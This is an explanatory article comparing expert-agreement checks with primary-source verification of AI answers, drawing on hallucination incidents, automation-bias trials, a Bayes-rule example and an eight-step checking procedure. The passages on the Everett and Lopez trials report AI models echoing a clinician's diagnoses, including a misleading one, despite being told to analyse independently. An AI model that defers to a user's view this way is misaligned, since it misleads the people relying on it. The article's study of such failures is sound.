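# When an expert's agreement is enough to accept an AI answer, and when to check the primary sources

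## The two checks and what each can catch

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, answers a question by generating plausible text that reads much the same whether or not it is true. Researchers call a false but plausible output a hallucination. Anyone who has to act on an answer can check it in two ways, which tend to miss different errors. The quick way is to compare the answer with what a qualified person already believes. The slower way is to find and read the document, record or dataset on which the answer ultimately rests.

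A case from English policing shows the difference. In October 2025 West Midlands Police sent a written report to Birmingham's safety advisory group, a local body that advises on public events, about an upcoming football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report listed Maccabi's most recent UK match as a game against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such game took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, by the chief inspector of constabulary (Cooke, 2026), cites an interviewee who said the false entry came from a Copilot search. The chief constable had denied that the force used AI for the report but later told MPs that the entry came from Copilot, according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026).

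Suppose an officer with long experience of football policing reads that line. European clubs play in England all the time, the date is recent, the competition is real, and nothing jars, so the line passes. Now suppose a clerk with no interest in football opens the competition's official results for that date. The match is not there, and the line fails. The police report had in fact gone out with approval from the most senior level of the force, and Cooke found that some of its material had bypassed the force's own intelligence structure. (The false match did not cause the ban on away fans. The advisory group had settled on that advice eight days before the report.)

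### Asking whether an expert agrees

In an expert-agreement check, someone accepts or questions an AI answer based on whether it matches what a qualified person believes. The quickest way is for the expert to read the answer and judge whether it sounds right.

How well an expert's check works depends heavily on how closely the expert reads. In 2024 Google published a paper on Med-Gemini, its family of medical AI models. The paper included a scan report in which the model had diagnosed an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". Elementary anatomy is enough to spot the mistake, because the brain has basal ganglia and a basilar artery but no basilar ganglia. The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) recounts that the paper had more than 50 authors and that medical professionals reviewed it, yet the term was still published. A neurologist, Bryan Moore, later read the paper and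 caught it. Google calls the term a misspelling, while some of the doctors The Verge interviewed consider it a dangerous error.

In a more demanding version, the expert writes a blind answer, before seeing the AI's, and then compares the two. MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a chapter of a guide for researchers, recommends this order for peer review, where the reviewer should record a preliminary assessment before opening an AI tool. An expert who reads the AI's answer first can easily mistake "I see nothing wrong with this" for "I would have said this", and only the second is strong agreement.

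One can also ask several experts, but how far they agree with one another about the question is easy to confuse with whether they agree with the AI's particular answer. Five specialists may agree with one another and reject the AI's answer, or they may split three to two, in which case the AI's answer is bound to match the view of at least one of them.

Experts can agree and still be wrong. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact*, a study of how to check long research reports written by AI, that agreement cannot reveal a blind spot all the experts share. Experts may also agree because one defers to another. In the study's pilot work, second reviewers whose specialism differed slightly from the topic often deferred to the first reviewer, which raised the rate of agreement without making the verdicts more accurate.

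Something similar seems to have happened with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for testing AI systems. Expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to do a full accuracy check, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature, then compared the biology and chemistry answers with published research and judged about 29 percent of them incorrect or misleading. A review by Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, put the figure at 18 percent. Even the lower figure is high for questions that had passed expert review.

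### Going to the primary source

Primary-source verification means finding the primary source and reading it to see whether it supports the claim. A claim here is the smallest statement in an answer that someone can check on its own, so one sentence may contain several. The primary source is what the claim ultimately rests on, not someone's account of it. MIDAS states that an AI's characterization of a source is not the source, and the same is true of a characterization by a textbook or a colleague.

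What counts as primary varies by field:

- In law it is the judgment or the statute itself. A commentary, a headnote or another lawyer's brief is an account of it.
- In medicine it is the report of the trial, if the claim is about what a trial found, or the official standard, if the claim is about what doctors should do.
- In data work it is the raw records from which someone calculated the figure. A chart or a summary table comes later.
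- In software it is the behaviour of the program, so the check is to run the code.

Running code is the most tempting of these to over-trust. A program may pass every test and still solve the wrong problem. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) note in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* that such tools certify only narrow aspects of an output.

Sometimes the primary source no longer exists. The West Midlands report also claimed that 5,000 officers had policed an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam. The force's records of its briefing by Dutch commanders gave the number as about 2,000, but the commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 for a match in Paris. There was no recording of the briefing, and the officer who took handwritten notes had thrown them away. The inspectors could still ask the Dutch police how many officers they had sent, but could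 no longer establish what the Dutch police had said in the briefing.

The first check compares the answer with the expert's own knowledge and the second compares it with the primary sources, but the same person may do both. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists testing an AI system that answers questions about scholarly papers routinely moved from the first check to the second by going back to the papers. One did so to see whether a statement came from the main text or from a figure.

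### Which errors each check tends to catch

The ratings in this table follow from how each check works. They are not measured rates.

| Error in the AI answer | Expert-agreement check | Primary-source verification |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Weak. The reference looks right, and no expert knows every paper or case. | Strong. A search finds no such record. |
| Real source misreported | Weak, unless the expert remembers the source or the claim clashes with the field. | Strong. The text shows the difference. |
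| Outdated fact | Depends on how recently the expert has followed the question. | Strong if the checker opens the current version, weak if they open only the old source that the AI cited. |
| Wrong number | Weak, unless the number is absurd. | Strong. The record has the right one. |
| Sound fact wrongly applied | Strong, if the expert knows the particular case. | Weak. The source does support the fact. |
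| Important omission | Strong with a blind answer, weaker when the expert only reads. | Weak. The checker looks up what the answer contains. |
| Bad judgement | Fairly strong, though experts can share the mistake or disagree. | Weak. Usually no document settles the matter. |

Invented citations are the clearest reason to check primary sources. *CiteAudit* (2026) defines them as citations that appear plausible in form and content but match no valid scholarly record, so an expert could easily miss one. Complete inventions also seem to be common. *HALLMARK* (2026) sorted 72 false citations from three studies of real incidents and found that 40 were coherent, wholly fictional references. Another ten had a made-up DOI (the permanent identifier of a published paper), and five had a title that nearly matched a real one. This sample includes only false citations that somebody noticed, so it may underrepresent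 subtle alterations of real references, which are presumably harder to notice than papers that don't exist.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) includes a more misleading variant, drawn from court cases, in which a legal citation combines the name of one real case with the reference number of another. A lawyer who recognises the name may well feel reassured, but looking up the number immediately exposes the mismatch.

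An expert can sometimes spot an invented source without looking it up. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a classification of errors by legal AI systems, gives the example of an answer that relies on Article 1300 of a civil code with only 1,260 articles. A lawyer who works with that code every day might notice the error immediately. The same lawyer could easily miss the error in the paper's next example, in which the AI cites Article 1062 as the rule on joint marital debts. That article exists and concerns marriage, but it governs joint marital property. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) argues more generally that legal errors of this sort can be stylistically correct and still change the analysis, as when an AI system misstates what a court held.

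*LexAgentHallu* puts two errors into one category: describing a real source inaccurately, and citing a real source that does not apply to the case. These need to be distinguished when choosing a check, because anyone who opens the source will see that the description is wrong, but only someone who knows the case can see that an accurately described source does not apply. Medicine has the same problem. Suppose an AI system recommends a drug at the standard dose and cites the official guideline correctly, but the patient has failing kidneys and needs less. A doctor who knows the patient will reject the answer, but someone who only checks the citation will find the dose in the guideline and accept it.

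Both checks can fail when facts are outdated. One claim that Huang and colleagues re-examined was that medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder does not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A 2011 study supports the claim, but a 2024 study with longer follow-up reports a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The studies measured slightly different things, since the older one counted serious acute events, but after the 2024 study it seems much less safe to say flatly that the medication does not raise the risk. A checker who opens only the 2011 paper will accept the claim, and so will a doctor who last read about the question in 2015.

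Checking sources doesn't reveal omissions or poor judgement, because there is no claim to look up. If an answer lists four treatment options but leaves out the best one, each of the four may still have an impeccable source. For high-stakes work such as a grant narrative, MIDAS therefore recommends a domain expert for the second opinion, because more AI tools cannot replace someone who sees what the earlier ones missed.

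### False passes and false alarms

Either check can make two kinds of error. A false pass is a wrong answer that the check accepts, and a false alarm is a right answer that it questions or rejects. Kiyani and colleagues, who study when a check that uses few resources is good enough, call these incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection. They measure false passes as a share of the wrong answers and false alarms as a share of the right ones. Otherwise, a check can look excellent merely because most of the answers were right. If 95 percent of the answers are right, a reviewer who approves everything is correct 95 percent of the time despite accepting every wrong answer.

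It is not rare for experts to pass false claims on difficult material. Huang and colleagues gave PhD-level specialists AI-written reports on questions from the specialists' own fields, and hid among the claims some whose correct verdict was already known. The specialists judged 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so even if the specialists misjudged every true one, they must have passed about a quarter of the false ones. Huang and colleagues call the specialists "unassisted", which seems to mean without AI help, not without access to the literature. The result is therefore not a pure measure of judging by plausibility, and is if anything more worrying because the specialists could apparently have consulted the literature.

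Source checks raise false alarms too, typically when the checker treats one source as all the evidence. SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims with verdicts based on paper abstracts, lists as false the claim that bone marrow cells contribute to adult macrophages, a type of immune cell. That verdict is based on an abstract that describes a limited contribution in one experimental setting. Huang and colleagues re-examined the general claim and judged it true.

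An AI system's explanation of its answer can make a reader more or less likely to accept it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures whether such explanations help a rater tell right answers from wrong ones, and reports that rewording them or adding well-calibrated expressions of confidence does not help. The raters were mostly other language models, so the result is limited evidence about people, but it does not support the idea that a better-written explanation makes an answer easier to check.

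### What the choice depends on

Most people already choose between the checks intuitively. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used AI systems, 38 percent said that they always verify the output, 51 percent that they do so selectively and 11 percent that they never do. These figures are self-reported, and some participants who claimed to verify everything also admitted to relying on AI summaries without checking them. One participant described checking more when an error would do more damage, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed illogical. The first two conditions are sensible, but the third is weak because the invented West Ham match did not seem illogical to anyone who approved the report.

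The choice between accepting an expert's agreement and checking the primary sources should depend on three things. One is the stakes, meaning how much harm would result from acting on a wrong answer, who would bear it, and whether anyone could undo it. A wrong date in private notes does almost no harm, but a wrong dose may kill someone other than the person who skipped the check.

The number of claims also limits source checking. Huang and colleagues report that a single AI-written research report can contain hundreds of claims and that one hard claim can take hours to resolve. Their own project used more than 400 hours of expert time. Nobody will spend that long on every report, so somebody has to decide which claims to check against the sources and which to give only a quick reading.

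The last is how borderline the evidence is, meaning whether it is mixed or incomplete enough that competent experts may disagree. SciFact also contains the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, marked as true. The underlying study found no convincing link for the common variants of the gene. For one rare mutation, however, carriers had an estimated 2.26 times the odds of the disease, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.99 to 5.15, where 1 would mean no difference. Two careful readers of the study may disagree about whether that result shows a probable effect or no proven effect. The flat claim was shown to be wrong only by the wider genetics literature, in which CHEK2 is considered a moderate-risk gene.

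## How much an expert's agreement tells you

An expert's agreement can be strong evidence that an AI answer is right, or almost no evidence. It depends on how much more often the expert agrees when the AI is right than when it is wrong. If an expert accepts nearly every answer, their agreement is very little evidence that this one is right. Experience and qualifications make an expert's agreement stronger evidence only to the extent that they help the expert tell right answers from wrong ones.

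### Putting a number on agreement

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, turns the two rates into a result. Let *p* be the probability that the AI's answer is right before the expert considers it, *a* the share of right answers with which the expert agrees, and *b* the share of wrong answers with which the expert agrees. Once the expert has agreed, the probability that the answer is right is:

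*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The rule is easier to use with odds. The new odds that the answer is right are the old odds multiplied by *a*/*b*, where *b* is the rate of false passes and 1 − *a* is the rate of false alarms. If *a* and *b* are equal, the ratio is 1, and even a distinguished expert's agreement leaves the odds unchanged.

If an AI answers a certain kind of yes/no question correctly 90 percent of the time, the odds that its answer is right start at 9 to 1. (The rates in this example are invented.) An expert who is right 85 percent of the time then answers the same question without seeing the AI's answer. When the AI is right, the expert agrees 85 percent of the time. When the AI is wrong, the expert agrees only by also being wrong, which happens 15 percent of the time. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds by 85/15, or about 5.7, and raises them to 51 to 1, so the AI's answer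 is now about 98.1 percent likely to be right.

An expert who reads the AI's answer first and then judges whether it seems right might agree with 95 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones. Agreement is then only about 1.6 times as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong, so it raises the probability that the answer is right from 90 percent to about 93.4 percent.

The difference is easier to see in a batch of 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong:

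| | Blind answer | AI's answer read first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the expert agrees with | 765 | 855 |
| Wrong answers the expert agrees with | 15 | 60 |
| Chance the AI is right if the expert agrees | 98.1% | 93.4% |
| Chance the AI is right if the expert disagrees | 61.4% | 52.9% |

An expert who reads the AI's answer first lets through four times as many wrong answers as a blind expert. Reading first probably still feels like the better check from day to day, because it raises 45 false alarms instead of 135. The last row shows that when the blind expert disagrees, the AI is still more likely to be right than wrong, so disagreement justifies looking further but not replacing the AI's answer with the expert's.

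These figures depend heavily on the question's difficulty and the number of possible answers. If the AI is right only half the time on a harder kind of question, agreement from the blind expert raises the probability to 85 percent, while agreement from the expert who reads first raises it to only 61 percent. On a yes/no question, an expert and an AI that are both wrong must give the same answer. If the question is open and the blind expert's wrong answers match the AI's wrong answers only one time in five, *b* falls from 15 to 3 percent and agreement raises the probability to about 99.6 percent. Agreement on an exact figure or an unusual diagnosis is therefore much better evidence than agreement on "yes", provided that nothing led the expert and the AI to the same wrong answer.

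Real teams rarely know their own rates, but they can estimate them by secretly including answers with known verdicts among those an expert reviews, as Huang and colleagues did with their hidden claims.

### Why experts and AI systems make the same mistakes

The figure of 98.1 percent depends on the assumption that the blind expert is as accurate on questions the AI gets wrong as on those it gets right. In practice, a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

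Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, collected data that can test this. They gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA and gave a final answer. CORA searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The published counts imply that the physicians' first answers were right in 73 percent of the cases where CORA was right, but in only 52 percent of the cases where CORA was wrong. Suppose the blind expert in the yes/no example was also right on only half of the questions that the AI got wrong. An answer they agreed on would then be right 93.9 percent of the time instead of 98.1 percent, which is hardly better than if the expert had read the AI's answer first.

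An expert and an AI can also agree because they share a common misconception. Language models learn from the same kinds of textbooks and review articles that experts do, so a mistake that is widespread in a field is likely to turn up in both. A doctor who last read about attention deficit medication in 2015 will agree with an AI system that relies on the 2011 study. Having each answer without seeing the other's response prevents copying, but it doesn't correct a mistake that both had already learned.

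People who first see a proposed answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Researchers also describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong.

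These figures make the invented rate of 60 percent look fairly realistic. The very experienced radiologists misrated about 55 percent of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The inexperienced ones misrated about 80 percent, and they rated almost exactly the same share correctly when the suggestion was right. If all of their mistakes followed the suggestion, the ratio was about 1 and their agreement was no evidence that the suggestion was right. This is the worst case, because some of their wrong ratings may have differed from the suggestion.

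Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group given sound recommendations. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment.

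The effect on someone who actually reads a wrong recommendation is probably larger than the measured effect. The scores average over all six cases, but only three contained errors, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The researchers also designed the errors themselves, and errors that an AI system makes on its own may be easier or harder to notice.

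Experts are not always so easily misled. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized crossover trial in which pathologists worked with and without AI. The AI prediction they saw was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, but only 12 observations counted as harm from adopting an AI error, a tenth of the number of wrong predictions. The pathologists were doing their usual work on their usual material, with the evidence in front of them, which may explain the difference from the written cases. However, a system that is wrong only 2 percent of the time also offers few chances to be misled.

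An answer that reads well can persuade without being any more accurate. In a dermatology study led by Orson Xu, nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Xu's own university department, reports that for lay people the explanations brought the largest gain in accuracy when the AI was right, about 13 percent, and the largest loss when it was wrong, about 21 percent. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation came with bad advice. It held up less well when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgement, and explanations that came first led to particularly strong deference.

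Citations seem to persuade experts more than eloquence does. In Chanda and colleagues' study, there were 48 decisions in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of CORA's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the citations weren't assigned at random, so physicians who already doubted their answers may have judged the citations more favorably. Still, when a wrong answer appeared to have a source, physicians usually gave up a right answer they had already written.

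An expert and an AI can also agree because the AI copies the expert. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 70 clinicians worked through cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group the AI gave its analysis first, and in the other the clinicians went first and entered their own analysis along with the case. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently in both groups. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 3 percent of the time when the AI went first and 48 percent of the time when it went second. When the AI lists the same three diagnoses as a clinician in the second group, it may therefore be repeating the clinician's analysis rather than confirming it.

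*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how a clinician's input changes AI diagnoses, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 configurations of eight AI models. Before the models saw an expert's diagnoses, at least three of their own matched the expert's in 65.8 percent of simulations. After they saw them, this rose to 93.5 percent, even though the models were instructed to do their own analysis. The researchers then gave the models the reasoning of an imaginary clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis. On average, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often, but the drop ranged from practically nothing for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Newer models that reason at length before answering were generally harder to mislead, so the problem may shrink.

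A patient's mistaken view can have the same effect. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports that all six models in its simulations became markedly less accurate at diagnosis when the simulated patient held a biased view of the problem. Conversation without such a bias made little difference to their accuracy.

### Why agreement feels stronger than it is

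This would matter less if people discounted agreement that had little value as evidence. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, designed an experiment in which agreement had no such value. They asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. The model had assessed each car three times: from the photographs, from the technical specifications, and from both together. All of the participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones.

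The researchers selected the cars so that the combined verdict was right exactly 75 percent of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Participants therefore could not use agreement to judge whether the advice was right. Yet when the verdicts agreed, showing them separately increased the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8 to 80 percent, and the share of wrong advice from 62.5 to 75 percent. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them separately had almost no effect.

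These participants' acceptance was weak evidence that the AI was right. They followed 80 percent of its correct advice and 75 percent of its wrong advice, a ratio of about 1.07. By Bayes' rule, learning that one of them had accepted the AI's verdict would raise the probability that it was right from 75 percent to about 76. Their decisions still became more accurate overall, because the AI was right more often than they were and they followed it more. A team can easily mistake such a gain for evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

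The researchers excluded dealers and appraisers and studied ordinary car buyers, so the results may be different for experts. The advice was wrong for only eight of the cars with matching verdicts. But the same problem applies to agreement between experts. Both verdicts came from the same model and could share its errors, just as two specialists who trained in the same department can share errors.

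When an AI agrees with someone's own answer, that person usually stops looking for other answers. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 lay people chose a diagnosis for a written case before they heard a recommendation. They changed their diagnosis 45.7 percent of the time when the recommendation contradicted it, but only 1.2 percent of the time when the recommendation confirmed it. Confirmation also raised their confidence, even though it was no evidence that they were right, because the researchers had written the recommendations in advance to agree or disagree with whatever the participant chose.

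Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe a study by Rosbach and others in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI estimate. When the AI made the same mistake as a pathologist, its estimate reinforced the mistake, an effect Rosbach and her co-authors call false confirmation. The AI's matching error was reassuring because the pathologists had already given their own estimates.

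### Whose intuition to trust

Some experts' first impressions are far better than others'. Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied firefighters and nurses with very good intuitions, tried to work out why their views differed so much. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an intuition deserves trust when the environment has recognisable signs that predict what will happen and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

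An anaesthetist is well placed to judge an AI answer about how a patient's blood pressure will respond to a drug during an operation. The body responds in fairly regular ways, the anaesthetist has seen this thousands of times, and the monitor shows within minutes whether a prediction was right. If the answer seems wrong to the anaesthetist, it probably is, and their agreement is good evidence that it is right.

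When a political analyst agrees with an AI answer about how a new tariff will affect employment over the next ten years, their agreement mostly shows that the answer fits the outlook they already had. The analyst may have as many years of experience as an anaesthetist and know far more about their own field, but they have had little chance to learn which first impressions to distrust. Each tariff comes in different circumstances, the result takes years to appear, and people then argue over what caused it.

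One person may meet the conditions for some questions and not for others, so professions can't be neatly sorted into those that meet them and those that don't. The same anaesthetist gets no feedback on whether a drug affects patients' memory five years later, because the patients have gone home. An officer who has policed fifty football matches has learned how crowds behave, but that doesn't help much in judging whether a particular match took place.

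An expert who meets the conditions in their own field may still not meet them for spotting AI mistakes. Experts learn from colleagues' work that a muddled argument or a clumsy use of terms often accompanies an error. AI systems can make serious errors in competent prose, so an expert who relies on those signs will miss them. The expert can't learn better signs unless someone later tells them which AI answers were wrong.

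Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, show how much that feedback matters. In four experiments, people answered difficult questions in subjects like physics and probability, then discussed some of them with an advisor, usually an AI, for up to five minutes each. Some of the AI assistants always argued for the correct answer and others always for a wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful assistants 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful ones 21 percent. Without that feedback, the unhelpful assistants persuaded people 48 percent of the time and the helpful ones 38 percent, which Jones and colleagues regard as equally persuasive.

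The questions were chosen to be hard for the participants, and in an earlier test with students, only about half of the answers were right. Experts have more knowledge to help them resist a bad argument. But they are most eager to consult AI systems on subjects they know less well, where they are more like these participants.

### What the quick check does well

An expert's opinion is still useful. In the invented example, the blind expert flags 85 of the 100 wrong answers in the time it takes to answer the question. Checking the source can take far longer. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, watched ten biologists use an AI agent to analyse their own images of tissue. One of them wanted to inspect the cells behind a result and took 24 minutes from the first failed attempt to get a working view of the image.

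An expert's judgement is also useful when the team can't check a source. The record may be confidential, behind a paywall, in a language nobody on the team reads, or gone, like the notes of the Dutch police briefing. Sometimes there isn't time to check before acting. An experienced nurse who thinks a dose is ten times too high should stop the infusion first and find the guideline afterwards.

Experts also catch correct facts that are wrongly applied, such as a standard dose recommended for a patient with failing kidneys. The biologists in Hugie and colleagues' study used their knowledge of the tissue and its molecular markers (substances that help identify cell types) to decide whether the AI's output made sense. All ten also inspected images, so they could check the output against evidence as well as their own knowledge. The pathologists in the lung trial, who adopted few of the AI's mistakes,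 could also see the evidence.

An expert's objection usually tells you more than an expert's agreement. If an expert says "This can't be right, because the patient has only one kidney", everyone has something specific to check. But an expert who says "Looks fine to me" may have compared the answer carefully with what they know, skimmed it, or deferred to the AI, and the person who receives the answer usually can't tell which.

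### Making agreement worth more

**The expert should write a blind answer and keep it from the AI.** The answer should be specific enough that a third person could tell whether it matches the AI's. "Probably an infection" is too vague because it would match many different answers. The expert should also keep hints such as "I assume this is bacterial, can you confirm?" out of the prompt, since otherwise the AI may just be repeating the expert's view. If the AI has to see that view, it helps to tell it that the view is uncertain. Lopez and colleagues found that this restored the accuracy that three recent models had lost to misleading input.

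The expert's blind answer is the one to count. An answer changed after reading the AI's may well be better, but it is no longer independent support. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, seeing CORA's answers raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But where CORA was wrong, the physicians' wrong answers rose from 44 of 92 to 61 of 92 after they saw its answer. Counting only the final answers would have shown more agreement with CORA, but that agreement would have been weaker evidence that CORA was right.

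Answering before seeing the AI's analysis doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between clinicians who answered first (82 percent) and those who saw the AI's analysis first (85 percent). Clinicians using only conventional resources scored 75 percent. The group that saw the AI's analysis first did better on the final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so following it was a good strategy in that trial. The purpose of a blind answer is to let someone else judge how much the expert's agreement is worth, which matters most when nobody knows yet how good the AI is on this kind of question.

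It helps to write down the reasons as well as the verdict, because two people can agree for different reasons, and one person's reasons may be bad. Suppose a lawyer and an AI system both conclude that a contract term is unenforceable, the lawyer because a recent judgment struck down a similar term and the AI because of a statute that Parliament has since repealed. They agree, but the AI's reasoning is wrong and will cause trouble if someone copies it into a brief. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied this distinction using everyday moral dilemmas in which an AI advisor could share a person's decision, their reasons or both. Asked whom they would consult, participants most often chose the advisor that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the result concerns what people want from advice,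 not how to detect errors, but it shows that people can treat the verdict and the reasons separately.

The expert's reasons have to be their own. An expert who writes "agreed, for the reasons given" adds very little to the AI's answer. In the car-price experiment, adding the AI's explanations increased the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, but people rejected no more of the wrong advice than before.

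An expert should look for what would make an AI answer wrong, because reading it to see whether it makes sense invites them to find reasons why it does. Klein's remedy for overconfident plans, the premortem, is to imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why. The same method works on an AI answer. The expert assumes it turned out to be wrong and writes down the most likely cause. Perhaps the guideline changed last year, the study excluded patients like this one, or the figure is for a different country. The expert can look up each of these.

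A warning from outside can prompt the same search. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other AI models rated the recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, an error planted by a researcher may be fairly easy for other models to detect, while one they would have made themselves may be much harder. A red light is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a green light only adds agreement from systems that may have learned from much the same text.

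The search should be for evidence that could settle the question, as the official results would have done for the invented West Ham match.

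## How to verify an answer against primary sources

A football result is very easy to check because you only need to look for the match by date in one official list. Most AI answers are harder to check because they make several claims at once, their links often lead to someone's summary, and the original document may have changed since that person read it. It helps to work in a fixed order with the quickest questions early, since an early failure can save an hour of reading.

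### The procedure

1. Split the answer into claims. Each one should keep its conditions, such as the dose, the year or the type of patient. Without them a claim is easier to confirm, but it is no longer the claim that anyone will act on.
2. Mark the claims that the decision depends on. If nobody would act differently were a claim false, it can wait.
3. Find the source by following the AI's link and also by searching independently. The independent search should start from the question, not from the AI's wording, and should aim for whoever issued the rule, ran the study or kept the record.
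4. Confirm that the source exists. The title, authors, date and reference number should all belong to the same document.
5. Read the passage and decide whether it supports the claim. This includes the sentences around it, the footnotes and the column headings. A passage on the same topic is not yet support.
6. Decide whether it applies to this case, with the same kind of patient, the same country, the same product and the same meaning of the terms.
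7. Decide whether it is current and representative. For a rule, that means finding the version in force on the relevant date. For a research finding, it means looking for corrections, retractions and other studies of the same question.
8. Record the exact passage, its location, the date of the check and the verdict.

The independent search is the easiest step to skip because the AI has already supplied a link. But that link leads only to a source the AI found to go with its answer. A checker who reads only the linked 2011 study of attention deficit medication will miss the 2024 one. A search for the opposite of the claim ("medication raises cardiovascular risk") would probably find it.

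An AI system can cite a nonexistent paper for a true claim, so the checker needs one verdict for the citation and another for the claim. The verdict on the claim can be "supported", "contradicted" or "unresolved". "Unresolved" applies when the checker can't open the source or the source doesn't settle the question. Teams that allow only the first two verdicts tend to mark many doubtful claims as supported.

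Recording the passage makes the next person much more likely to read the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people without special expertise to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Two evidence documents were available on the same screen, one click away. Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as their most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, the sources were web links, and participants opened at least one only 22 to 28 percent of the time. The tasks differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is a good reason to paste the passage next to the claim.

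The record should also name the source. Warren and colleagues deliberately left out who had written each document, but participants still tried to guess how reliable the writers were.

### How long an opened ampule keeps

One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how long a single-dose ampule is good for after someone punctures it in a sterile environment. The test's reference answer is one hour, which the question's author attributed to the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), an organisation that sets standards for medicines. FutureHouse challenged this answer in its wider audit of the test.

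An ampule is a small sealed glass container that can't be closed again once the user snaps off its neck, whereas a vial has a rubber stopper that a needle goes through. An experienced pharmacist might already find the word "puncture" odd, but someone without that experience would have no reason to object, because an hour sounds cautious enough.

Suppose a pharmacy wants to know whether it may keep a half-used ampule, and an AI system gives it the same answer. The answer contains three claims: that the USP standard covers opened ampules, that it allows one hour, and that the hour applies in a sterile environment. The pharmacy's decision depends on all three.

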